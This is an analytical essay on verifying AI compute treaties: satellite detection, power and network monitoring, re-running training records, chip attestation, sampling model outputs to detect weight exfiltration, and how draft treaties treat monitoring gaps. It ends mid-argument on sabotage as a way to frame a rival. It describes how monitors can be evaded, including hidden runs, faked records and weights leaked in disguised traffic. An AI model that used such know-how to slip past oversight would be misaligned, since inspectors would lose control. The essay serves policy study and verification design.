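Records of the world's frontier AI chips are far from complete. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owned them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.1 million to China and about 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. It had matched only 15% of all the chips to specific buildings, although it was looking only for large sites. Commercial secrecy and poor records could account for much of this gap, but the gap is dozens of times larger than the hypothetical data centre.

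According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 chips of the H100's generation, but may miss smaller ones. A site just below that size could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. In their analysis, finding hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail as forbidden runs get smaller.

### Power and network readings

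Inspectors can also compare a site's electricity use with what its declared jobs should need. Devices attached to the network cables can record the data passing between chips, which helps reveal training because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates. The check is inconclusive if the readings don't fit the declared jobs, which can happen when a cooling system fails or a job crashes. It is also inconclusive if some readings are missing, which a loose cable can cause.

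Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study gives a false-positive rate for detecting training this way. Small meter errors could also hide a training run. If the hypothetical data centre draws 100 megawatts, a 2% meter error would equal the power used by about 2,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 145 days.

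Combining several signals works better. Ansari reports that software that looked at power, network traffic and activity inside the chips identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But the operators in those tests were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the software against disguised jobs. If it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless jobs, a site that ran 1,000 of them a week would produce 50 false alarms. The software also recognises training of any size, most of which an agreement with a cap would allow.

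Scher and Thiergart see more promise in restricting the network itself. Groups of, say, 128 chips would have fast connections to each other but very slow ones to the rest of the building. The slow links could carry a model's text answers but not the updates needed for a large training run. After a gap in monitoring, an inspector could still examine the cabling, although someone might have altered it during the gap and then restored it.

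### Re-running parts of a training record

A more direct check is to repeat some of the declared work. Under this method, which *OVIG* (2026), a paper on verifying AI training, calls Proof-of-Learning, the developer keeps enough of a record for someone else to repeat selected steps. Under an AI compute agreement, the process might work like this:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights and notes which data it used between snapshots.
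2. It immediately sends the inspectors a hash of each snapshot, a short code that reveals nothing about the file but would no longer match if anyone altered it.
3. The inspectors later choose a few intervals at random and repeat the training between those snapshots on computers that both sides trust.
4. If the results match the saved snapshots closely enough, the inspectors accept the record.

Repeating the whole run from scratch would not help. *SciCheck* (2026), another paper on verifying training, explains that two honest runs with different random starting weights produce different models, both valid. Short stretches can be repeated from a fixed starting point, but the results may still differ slightly.

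The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips round far more finely, but they add billions of numbers in an order that can vary with the hardware and software. Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) note in *Hawkeye* that Nvidia does not specify some of these details for its chips, so even a correct computation may not match bit for bit.

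The inspectors therefore have to decide how large a difference to tolerate, with the same trade-off between false alarms and missed cheating as in a plutonium stocktake. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) measured the differences when training was repeated on other devices and found that they grew with the length of the repeated stretch. More frequent snapshots keep the stretches short but slow the training.

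Hardware failures cause a different kind of mismatch. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a 54-day period of training on about 16,000 H100 chips. The run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, nearly eight times a day, and confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the stoppages. At the same rate per chip, the hypothetical data centre would have almost 50 stoppages a day. Newer hardware may be more or less reliable, but failures will remain routine at sites of this size.

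After each failure, the developer goes back to the last good snapshot and repeats the lost work, so an accurate record contains abandoned stretches and idle chips. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on effective training. But if interruptions took up a tenth of the hypothetical data centre's time, they would use 7.2 million chip-hours a month, slightly more than a run of 10²⁵ FLOP requires. Inspectors would need evidence that the crashes were real, such as error logs or the failed parts. They could not reject all records with unexplained crashes, because hardly any large training run would pass.

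### Hardware attestation

Attestation relies on a secret key built into the chip. When the chip starts up, it records which software it has loaded and signs the record with the key. An inspector can then check the signature remotely and compare the recorded software with an approved list.

The result is inconclusive if the signature is missing or out of date, or if the software is not on the list. A network outage could explain a missing or outdated signature, and a routine update could explain unlisted software. Replacing a faulty circuit board can also leave the inspector with an unregistered key.

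Security researchers have compromised attestation hardware, so a valid signature is strong evidence but not proof. A newly discovered flaw could also cast doubt on years of signatures from every chip of the same design. All the parties that used those chips would lose some verifiability at once, without having done anything.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect existing commercial designs to be too weak for many treaty purposes, because their makers are in a hurry and plan for less capable attackers than a government. They propose new security processors that rival countries would design or check together. Inspectors would take one finished device in a thousand for detailed testing. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them.

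Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own computing would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. An agreement signed before then would have to rely mainly on the other checks.

### Sampling a deployed model's answers

Inspectors can check deployment by asking for a sample of a model's answers and trying to reproduce them. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To choose each token, it scores every option, adds random noise to the scores and picks the option with the highest total. A number called a seed determines the noise, so inspectors who have the prompt, the model and the seed should be able to predict almost every token.

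In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. They generated about a million tokens in each of several honest setups with different chips and software, and in setups with deliberate faults. More than 98% of the operator's tokens matched the checker's. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method reliably detected a heavily compressed version of the model, usually within a few hundred tokens.

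Smaller changes were harder to find. For the largest model, normal variation between two types of chip hid a slight increase in the randomness of its answers. When the checker used the same chips and software as the operator, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the increase. One honest setup with different software differed from the reference about as much as one of the deliberate faults did. Karvonen and colleagues left that setup out of their main analysis. An AI compute agreement would similarly have to list which software counts as honest.

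They also describe a real fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the company's models from choosing the most likely tokens, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. An inspector who sampled those answers would have found many mismatches caused by a software bug.

False alarms add up as inspectors check more answers. If each answer had a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, an honest operator would have a 92% chance of at least one in 250 answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives its method's false-positive rate as below 1% in the abstract and as 0.01% in the introduction. Over a million checks, a rate of 1% would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.01% about 100.

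In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) studied how false alarms accumulate. They collected 250 honest answers from each of four models and drew 1,000 random sequences of 250 answers from them. They then compared two rules for raising an alarm. The simple rule raised one at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' method classed as dangerous. The new rule combined weak evidence from many answers.

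| Model | Honest tokens that did not match | Honest answers with a mismatch | Honest sequences flagged by the simple rule | Honest sequences flagged by the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41% | 98% | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 75% | 100% | 0% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to Rinberg and colleagues, who did not specify how to combine results over time. But it shows how badly a reasonable test of single tokens can perform when inspectors apply it continuously.

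The new rule starts with an evidence score of 1 and raises an alarm if the score reaches 200. The score rises when an answer has a mismatch that rounding rarely produces, and otherwise falls or stays the same. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues choose the size of these changes so that an honest operator's score does not grow on average, which limits its chance of ever reaching 200 to at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%. With another 0.5% allowed for errors in measuring the honest mismatch rate, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts.

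The new rule quickly caught the less sophisticated leaks of model weights but missed some slow and careful ones. The 1% guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and software stay similar to those used for calibration. A software update could make an honest operator look guilty until inspectors recalibrated the test.

Two alternatives would avoid statistical judgement. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system in which every honest re-run gives exactly the same output, so any difference is an error or a deviation. This requires tight control of the hardware and software, which large operators with several generations of chips may not accept. Cryptographic proofs could show that a computation was correct without anyone repeating it, but they are slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a single 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model would take more than a month.

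### What a later check can recover

The plutonium at Tokai could be measured again, but past computation leaves nothing in the chips to measure. Checking the trained model does not help much either, because copying a model leaves the original unchanged. A careful enough stocktake will reveal that plutonium has been stolen, but counting the files in a data centre cannot show how many copies of a model exist elsewhere.

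A gap in the records can sometimes be repaired if part of the evidence was stored elsewhere. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes that devices on network cables send inspectors only hashes of the traffic, while the operator stores the traffic itself. Inspectors could later choose random samples to be examined in a secure room, and only facts that both sides had agreed to disclose would leave the room. If the operator lost the traffic but the hashes survived, inspectors would know that data had passed through the cables but not what it was.

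Re-running parts of a declared training run can fill a gap in its monitoring. Suppose the cameras and network devices at the hypothetical data centre fail for 24 hours, and the operator says the chips spent the day on a permitted run. The record for that day has a snapshot every minute, which divides it into 1,440 intervals. If the operator faked a tenth of them to hide other work, a random check of 45 would have about a 99% chance of including at least one fake. Repeating 45 minutes of work by 100,000 chips takes 75,000 chip-hours, so a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips could do it in about three days.

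The check works only if the inspectors received the hashes promptly. Otherwise the operator could do the declared training later, or on other chips, and claim that it was the missing day's work. The check also requires the snapshots and the training data, and a site that was running thousands of small jobs might not have kept either.

When the digital evidence is gone, people may still know what happened. Baker and colleagues include interviews and whistleblower programmes among their six approaches, partly because these need no new technology. The value of both depends on how many people knew about the violation and how loyal they are. Koopmanschap and Barten would fall back on powering off hardware that inspectors cannot verify, as one draft treaty provides, but this would not show what the hardware had already been used for.

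Inspectors can find a clear technical mismatch without knowing what caused it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* lists possible causes such as a cheating attempt, a cosmic ray that flips one bit in memory, and a mistake in the checking software. It warns that an agreement would collapse if inspectors treated every bug as a violation, but that cheating would be easier if they accepted every excuse. It proposes studying typical false alarms in advance and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that always ends by attributing the mismatch to either error or malice. Studying false alarms first is good advice, but no procedure can guarantee an answer if the evidence no longer exists.

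### Private users and copied weights

Inspectors who sample answers after a gap in monitoring can catch a forbidden deployment that is still running, but not one that the operator switched off just before monitoring resumed.

Sampling also depends on the operator recording everything the chips produce. Many prompts and answers will contain medical questions, business plans or legal advice, and some customers will use a service only if it keeps no record of what they send. An operator may therefore have deleted the answers an inspector wants to see, either to keep a promise to customers or to comply with privacy law. Storing hashes instead of full copies would protect users better, but an inspector cannot use a hash once the original answer has been deleted.

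An agreement could limit this problem by requiring operators to keep encrypted answers for a fixed period, say 30 days, and by letting inspectors see only the result of a test. Customers who cannot accept even that might have to use separate chips, and inspectors would have to account for those chips' time another way.

Preventing someone from copying a model's weights is harder. Scher and Thiergart suggest very strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre, and close monitoring of all activity there. But a large model may take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that an attacker who controlled a server could leak a model of that size in about a day by hiding it in normal traffic, and that their checks would increase the time to more than 200 days.

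A copy of a model running on a few dozen chips in an ordinary office building would be far too small for satellites to detect. If inspectors lost track of a data centre for a day, they could later confirm that its chips were running only approved models, but they could not rule out that a copy had left. Hackers from a third country could also have stolen the weights, so finding a copy elsewhere would not show that the government had sent it there.

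### Estimates made from outside

When inspectors cannot get in, a rival government may try to estimate the size of a training run from chip purchases, electricity use and the quality of the finished model. AI companies usually keep the true figures secret, so outsiders rarely find out how accurate such estimates are. Anthropic provided an unusual test on 4 December 2026, when its chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models it had released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reported that some of these were among the most capable models at the time of their release.

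Anthropic said that most of its Claude models this year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes (*David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). The two statements could both be true, since Anthropic was describing most of its own models and Sacks may have had larger ones in mind.

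Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of this kind, gives a clearer example in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion of the disclosure. He recalls guessing that the first training run for the Claude Opus 4 series took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips. He now thinks that 25,000 chips is more likely and that several of the series' models were below 10²⁶ FLOP. If an agreement had capped training at 10²⁶ FLOP, his first estimate would have put the run at three times the limit, even though the developer had probably complied.

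Such errors are easy to make because an estimate multiplies several uncertain numbers. Nesov had to guess the precision of the arithmetic, how efficiently the chips worked, the size of the model and the amount of training data. If three of these guesses were each 50% too high, the result would be 3.4 times too high. Analysts who shared the same assumptions would also share the error, much as American seismologists did when they estimated the size of Soviet nuclear tests as if the rock there were like the rock under Nevada.

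Anthropic could correct a mistaken outside estimate by publishing its own figure. A government accused of breaking an AI compute agreement would find that harder, because its rival would have little reason to believe the figure without seeing the records behind it. An outside estimate can justify a request for those records, but alone it is weak evidence of a violation unless it exceeds the cap by much more than the estimator's past errors.

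The disclosure could also lead to lower caps. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended since June that rules for large developers start at 10²⁵ FLOP, because a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss some highly capable models. If an international agreement set its cap at the lower figure, inspectors would have to investigate many short gaps that they could safely ignore under the higher one.

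## What draft AI agreements do when checks fail

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft of an AI compute agreement. The draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, aims to stop anyone from building AI capable of destroying humanity and would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. For hardware that inspectors cannot verify, it relies mainly on a shutdown rule. It does not make an unverifiable data centre a violation in itself, and it does not specify when such a site could become one or when another country could attack it.

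Governments have not negotiated or tried any of the proposals discussed here, so the texts are evidence of what their authors think would work, but not of what states would accept or how a rule would perform. Scher and colleagues call their numerical limits best guesses and leave many details to unwritten annexes. They also caution that a precedent in an older treaty shows only that a measure is feasible. In a conference version with the same title, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) still see no political will for such an agreement.

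### The institute's draft, clause by clause

The draft would create an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body to run inspections. Within 120 days, each country would have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a declared site. These sites would be monitored continuously, with inspectors present at first. The table lists the clauses that matter most when checks fail.

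| Article | Trigger | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| V.7 | A chip is broken or surplus | It counts as working until someone certifies its destruction | Technical body |
| VI.2 | Inspectors cannot track a chip factory's output | The factory stops making AI chips | Technical body |
| VII.1(d) | Inspectors cannot verify compliance | Remote deactivation, if the chips allow it | Executive Council |
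| VII.3 | Current methods give too little assurance | The operator powers off the hardware, and inspectors check that it stays off | Technical body |
| X.3 | Credible information about dangerous AI activity | Inspectors get access within 24 hours | Executive Council, by consensus |
| XI | A party raises a concern | The accused acknowledges it within 36 hours and explains within five days | Executive Council, if the parties cannot settle it |
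| XII | Credible evidence of work aimed at superintelligence, in breach of the agreement | Sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes, as a last resort | Any party |

Article V.7 requires the owner to prove that a chip is gone. If the hypothetical data centre scrapped 2,000 faulty chips without getting a certificate, it would still be counted as having 2,000 working chips that no inspector could find, enough to complete a forbidden run in about two weeks. The same article bans destroying chips without oversight, so a government that obeyed it could not repeat Iraq's mistake of disarming without witnesses. An annex would have to set out the procedure, including for chips lost in a fire.

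Article VI.2 could be very expensive. According to Scher and colleagues, probably only two or three plants support the manufacturing process used for most AI chips. If monitoring failed at one of them, that plant would have to stop making AI chips until the technical body was satisfied, with no grace period for repairs. Stopping production would also not account for any chips that left the plant before inspectors noticed the failure.

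Remote deactivation is optional, and Scher and colleagues expect sufficiently secure hardware to take another two to five years to develop. Article VII.3 needs only a power switch and someone to watch it, so it could apply from the first day of the agreement.

The draft also requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site for any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the technical body can refuse a run if its staff do not get enough access to the training data. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the institute's companion text from If Anyone Builds It, instead gives the developer permission if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can give notice that it needs longer. Overworked inspectors would therefore delay honest developers under the main draft, but might let unchecked runs go ahead under the companion text.

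### From shutdown to force

Suppose the cameras at the hypothetical data centre fail for 24 hours while the institute's main draft is in force. The technical body could order the operator to switch off the chips until the cameras worked again, but the site could have completed a forbidden run in the first seven hours. Inspectors could repeat some of the work the operator declared for that day, but the draft does not specify what follows if the records are missing. Article VII.3 deals with the chips' possible future use, so the operator could apparently switch them back on once monitoring resumed.

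Another country could then raise a concern under Article XI, and an explanation would be due within five days. The drafters modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and they suggest that even five may be too long. If the chips stayed on, the site could perform 17 times the computation allowed for a single run in five days.

Article XI sets no penalty for a late or unconvincing answer. The accuser can take the matter to the Council, which may demand more monitoring, require the accused country to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective action. But the Council must first determine that a violation occurred, and the draft gives it no standard of proof. The draft also has no equivalent of paragraph 19 of the nuclear model agreement, which lets the IAEA's Board act when inspectors cannot verify compliance.

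A government that turned inspectors away or kept the chips running would break its duties under the draft. The text explicitly makes mistreating a whistleblower a violation but does not do the same for these breaches, though the Council could reasonably call them violations. One more sentence in the draft would be enough to add a rule on procedural breaches.

Under Article XII, a country can take protective action without waiting for the Council if it has credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence, or is about to, in breach of one of six listed articles. Article VII is on the list, so a refusal to switch off the chips would count as a breach, but the country would still need evidence that the aim was superintelligence.

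Under Article II.2(a), the parties must assume that AI development was aimed at superintelligence if nobody authorised it and it broke the training limits. This assumption concerns only motive and applies only after someone has established that forbidden development took place. A missing day of footage does not establish that, so the article is not a deemed-violation rule, although it resembles one at first sight.

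The outcome therefore depends on what counts as "credible evidence", which the draft does not define. A rival could argue that no government would defy a shutdown order unless it had a forbidden run to hide. The government might reply that the chips were supporting its air defences. Each state would judge for itself, and Scher acknowledges in a talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that benign and dangerous AI activities are hard to tell apart.

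The draft limits the use of force. Except in emergencies, milder measures such as sanctions must come first, and an attacker must publicly name its targets and its conditions for stopping. Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly strengthens deterrence and may help prevent misuse. They cite the strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, but those strikes also cut off most of the remaining monitoring there. An attack on an unverifiable data centre could also destroy records that might have settled the dispute.

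### When the accused sits on the Council

Suppose the United States suspects a data centre in China. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, needs the Council's consensus, and the draft does not exclude the accused country from the decision, so China could block the visit. It could also veto a shutdown order, because each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions. It could probably block a finding of violation too, though the draft requires consensus only for "proactive" decisions and does not define the term.

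The United States could appeal to the UN Security Council, where China also has a veto. If that failed, it would have to accept the uncertainty or act alone, through sanctions or force. China would face the same choice over an American site. The consensus rule lets either country block an inspection, but does not prevent the other from attacking.

The rule causes less trouble before a dispute begins. Either country's inspectors can stop a medium-sized training run by withholding approval, and routine monitoring of declared sites does not need a new vote. Both countries would also run their own verification programmes. Scher and colleagues defend the small Council because it reflects who holds power in AI, and they expect strong states to join only if the agreement serves their interests. They are probably right, but this does not help inspectors who are refused entry to a site. Excluding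 the accused member would not work in a council of two either, because the accuser would then decide alone.

The companion text to If Anyone Builds It proposes a council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. A majority could order an inspection or find a violation, so one accused power could not block either, but the accused country could still refuse to admit inspectors. The IAEA's Board has outvoted Russia and China over Iran several times, but inspectors have still not entered the bombed sites there.

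In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, to make inspections less dependent on accusations by governments. They used a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. They observe that challenge inspections have gone unused when the violator had a great power as its patron. They leave the calibration of the triggers and the rules of access to later work, so they do not settle what happens if a country refuses the inspectors or the inspection is inconclusive.

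Automatic triggers would need to be very accurate. Monitoring software could raise 50 false alarms a week at a busy site. If each one led to an inspection, that site alone would use up the institute's yearly limit of 20 challenge inspections for a whole country in about three days.

### Deciding in advance how much doubt to accept

Daley's reference case, a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs, is more modest. It is meant to reduce surprise rather than limit development. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and request access when the evidence suggested noncompliance.

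The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and how to respond to one. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or suspending access to each other's markets. These suit an unexplained gap better than force, because a government can reverse them if the gap turns out to have an innocent cause.

The reference case does not specify whether a missing record would be a significant breach. Read literally, it prohibits any run above the threshold unless the run is both declared and monitored, so a declared run would become a forbidden one if the cameras failed halfway through. Daley probably did not intend this, but negotiators who copied the wording could create a deemed-violation rule by accident.

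Daley also draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification for the view that politics decides how much doubt is acceptable. Gallagher covers the dispute over cavity decoupling, a way to muffle a nuclear test by carrying it out in a large underground cavity. The method could work, but how well depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a complete test ban could choose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and insist that any remaining chance of evasion ruled out a ban. Supporters could stress how difficult the evasion would be and what would happen to a state caught trying it.

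Officials could have the same argument about a day without cameras, and both sides could be correct. One side would multiply the number of chips by their top speed to estimate how large a model the chips could have trained. The other would point out that the operator had no spare data, no time to prepare and a customer's job already running.

Daley also describes how such arguments could escalate. A country that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stronger verification, which requires more access and so increases the fear of espionage.

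To slow this cycle, Daley wants experts to test doubts about the monitoring under threat models agreed by both sides. Other teams would repeat the tests, and the experts would publish how uncertain the results were. The Group of Scientific Experts did similar work on seismic monitoring for two decades before governments used its ideas in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley concedes that this is too slow for AI and proposes short cycles of joint tests, which could begin unofficially. The tests could help negotiators agree on how long a gap in monitoring could last at each kind of site before it mattered, which the institute's draft does not specify.

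Daley argues persuasively that the acceptable level of doubt is a political choice. But this is a reason to write a detailed rule before the first failure, because governments that waited until a camera broke would have to choose when they trusted each other least.

### Shutdown by default, and proposals without an answer

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes ways to build a shutdown rule into chips. One is offline licensing, which would let each chip perform only a fixed number of operations before it needed a new licence. If a regulator or treaty body refused to renew the licence, for instance because someone had moved the chip to a prohibited country, the chip would stop or slow down severely, even without an internet connection. Some hardware could also disable itself if it detected tampering.

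The size of the licence determines how much unverified computing is possible. To keep the hypothetical data centre from completing a run of 10²⁴ FLOP between renewals, the authority would have to limit each of its 100,000 chips to less than 10¹⁹ FLOP per licence. That is about seven hours of work, so the authority would have to renew every licence more than three times a day. Nobody would need to order a shutdown, and an accused government could not veto one unless it controlled the licences. But a fault at the licensing office could stop compliant data centres around the world.

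Al Ramiah and colleagues think a version that updates the firmware (built-in software) on existing chips could be ready within a year, but it would offer little protection against tampering by a well-funded opponent. They also warn that developers could split a large run into smaller ones that each stay under a cap.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty under which government AI safety institutes would examine models above a compute threshold. The examiners should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, and governments would have to pause development if the examiners determine that it does. The treaty does not cover the case where the examiners cannot tell. The proposal lists ways to monitor compute, including inspections and customs data, but specifies no consequence if these fail and leaves enforcement to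 the member states.

Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly acknowledge the same omission. They include a shutdown as a fallback for unverifiable hardware, but their analysis ends when someone detects a violation. They do not specify the response or what would make it strong enough to deter violations. They also leave out how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

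### Sovereignty, military sites and trade secrets

Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may limit an agreement before the technology does. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a government is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty. Governments will also want a plausible way to leave, because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly.

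Scher and colleagues reply that their draft centralises only the functions it must, and that companies would keep ownership of their chips. A country could also withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or permanently disable its large clusters, and other countries could still take protective action against it afterwards. The drafters want barriers to leaving because one departure could start a race to superintelligence. For a country with a large AI industry, these conditions would make the right to withdraw worth very little. They would stop a government under suspicion from leaving with its chips, but they might also lead it to refuse to join in the first place.

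Military data centres are harder to monitor because armed forces and intelligence agencies may not accept any foreign monitoring. Article VII.5 offers these sites more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during visits. Scher and colleagues insist that inspectors still be able to rule out dangerous AI work there, and they admit that treating these sites differently could seem unfair. Scholefield and colleagues' treaty would also cover military models.

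Lighter checks are more likely to leave doubt, and Article VII.3 makes no exception for military hardware. If checks on a military system left doubt, a government would have to choose between switching it off and breaking the agreement. It would probably keep the system running, especially in a crisis. The parties could reduce this risk by keeping military computing on small, separate clusters that inspectors could verify from outside.

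Companies worry about their trade secrets, and the institute's draft would require them to report all their training code and data before a medium-sized run. To protect these secrets, Scher and colleagues propose supervised access, logs of who looked at what, and a ban on inspectors taking data away. But Article X.4 requires the technical body to pass everything it receives or generates to the United States and China, unfiltered. American and Chinese developers could reasonably fear that their methods would reach competitors in the other country.

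Staffing could add to the problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who had studied one company's code would be valuable to its rivals.

Daley's proposal to let the inspected party check what information leaves the building could also protect trade secrets. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but that is still far from protecting a whole agreement. The institute's companion text has a simpler protection, under which the agency would keep information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation. It would then give every party enough evidence to judge the finding. A company could accept that more easily, but the United States and China would have to trust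 the agency whenever it reported that a gap was harmless.

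## Five possible rules tested on the same incidents

None of the draft agreements settles what an unexplained gap should mean, so negotiators would have to choose among the five rules or combine them. This section compares the rules by applying each one to the same six invented incidents. The results rest on assumptions rather than observation, since no government has ever applied any of these rules to AI chips. The comparison assumes that an impartial board follows one rule at a time to the letter, and that the burden-shifting rule allows 30 days.

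All six incidents happen at the hypothetical data centre with 100,000 chips. The agreement caps training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP and lets powerful models run only at monitored sites.

- A power fault stops the cameras for seven hours while the chips keep running, long enough for a tenth of the capped amount of training.
- An electrician cuts a seal during maintenance. The operator reports it at once, and a camera has filmed the whole job.
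- The government refuses an inspection because an intelligence agency uses part of the site.
- An unknown attacker disables a device that records network traffic and wipes its memory.
- Inspectors repeat 45 short stretches of a declared training run, and three do not match the operator's record.
- Someone copies a powerful model's weights to an office building that has no monitoring. The government says the copy is a backup.

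| Incident | Evidence rule | Procedural-breach rule | Burden-shifting rule | Deemed-violation rule | Shutdown rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera outage | No finding without other evidence | No breach | 30 days to account for the seven hours | Forbidden run | Chips off until the cameras work |
| Seal cut and reported | No finding | Breach, unless repairs are exempt | The footage clears the party | No loss, since the footage covers it | Chips stay on |
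| Inspection refused | More suspicion, but probably no finding | Breach | Noncompliance after 30 days, unless other evidence is enough | Forbidden run | Chips off, if anyone can confirm it |
| Monitor attacked | No finding | No breach | Noncompliance if the attacker wiped the only record | Forbidden run | Chips off until a new monitor works |
| Record fails re-execution | Finding only if ordinary errors are an unlikely cause | No breach without proof of falsification | 30 days to explain the mismatches | Forbidden run | Chips off until inspectors can rely on the records |
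| Weights moved | Finding only with evidence that the model ran there | Breach only if the agreement bans the transfer | Noncompliance, since other copies may exist | Forbidden deployment | The office's chips off, but the copy remains |

### Where each rule works and fails

An evidence rule protects innocent parties best, because the board makes a finding only when a violation is more likely than not. It handles the refused inspection worst, because the government that refuses also controls how much the board sees, so a cheater has reason to hand over as little as possible. Negotiators could let the board count a refusal against a party, but only if that party had turned down a way to satisfy inspectors without exposing secrets.

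Breaches of procedure are much easier to prove, as with North Korea's closed sites. But a procedural-breach rule fails when a training record does not match, because nobody has refused or disabled anything. A cheater could allow every inspection and hand over a false record. The agreement would therefore have to require operators to keep accurate records and send their hashes on time, and exempt urgent repairs that the operator reports promptly.

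A burden-shifting rule requires the party with the best access to the evidence to explain a gap, which gives that party a reason to keep backups. The rule is weak in the case of the moved weights, because the government can hand over the copy in the office but can never prove that there isn't another one, much as Iraq could not prove under Resolution 1441 that it had no weapons left. The agreement could list the steps that would be enough, such as surrendering the storage devices, opening the office and letting staff speak to inspectors in private. A government that took all of them would avoid a finding even if some doubt remained, though a careful cheater might escape in the same way.

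The case for a deemed-violation rule is strongest when a single forbidden run could do irreparable harm and leave no trace. The rule penalizes deleting the logs as heavily as the run itself, so a cheater doesn't gain by deleting them, as it would under most of the other rules. But a government that has lost seven hours of footage by accident already faces the full penalty, so it has less reason to avoid training a forbidden model as well.

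The rule handles the attack on the monitor worst, because it punishes the victim. Negotiators could limit the rule to parties that deliberately destroy records or refuse every safe way of checking. The narrower rule would be close to a procedural-breach rule with a very heavy penalty.

A shutdown rule is the fastest of the five because nobody has to decide who was at fault. It can keep a day without monitoring from becoming a month, but it does little about the moved weights. Even the power-off clause in the institute's draft would not affect a copy on a portable drive. In the same draft, Scher and colleagues would let a government move chips in an emergency if it notified the technical body as soon as practicable, and the body would then check that the transfer happened as reported. Extending this duty to weights could partly fix the problem by allowing backups that are reported and making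 secret ones a breach.

### Sabotage as a way to frame a rival

Under a deemed-violation rule, a country can get its rival punished by disabling one of the rival's monitors. Suppose that the penalty on the victim is worth 3 to the saboteur, that exposure would harm the saboteur by 6, and that p is the chance that investigators trace the attack. Sabotage pays if

3(1 − p) > 6p

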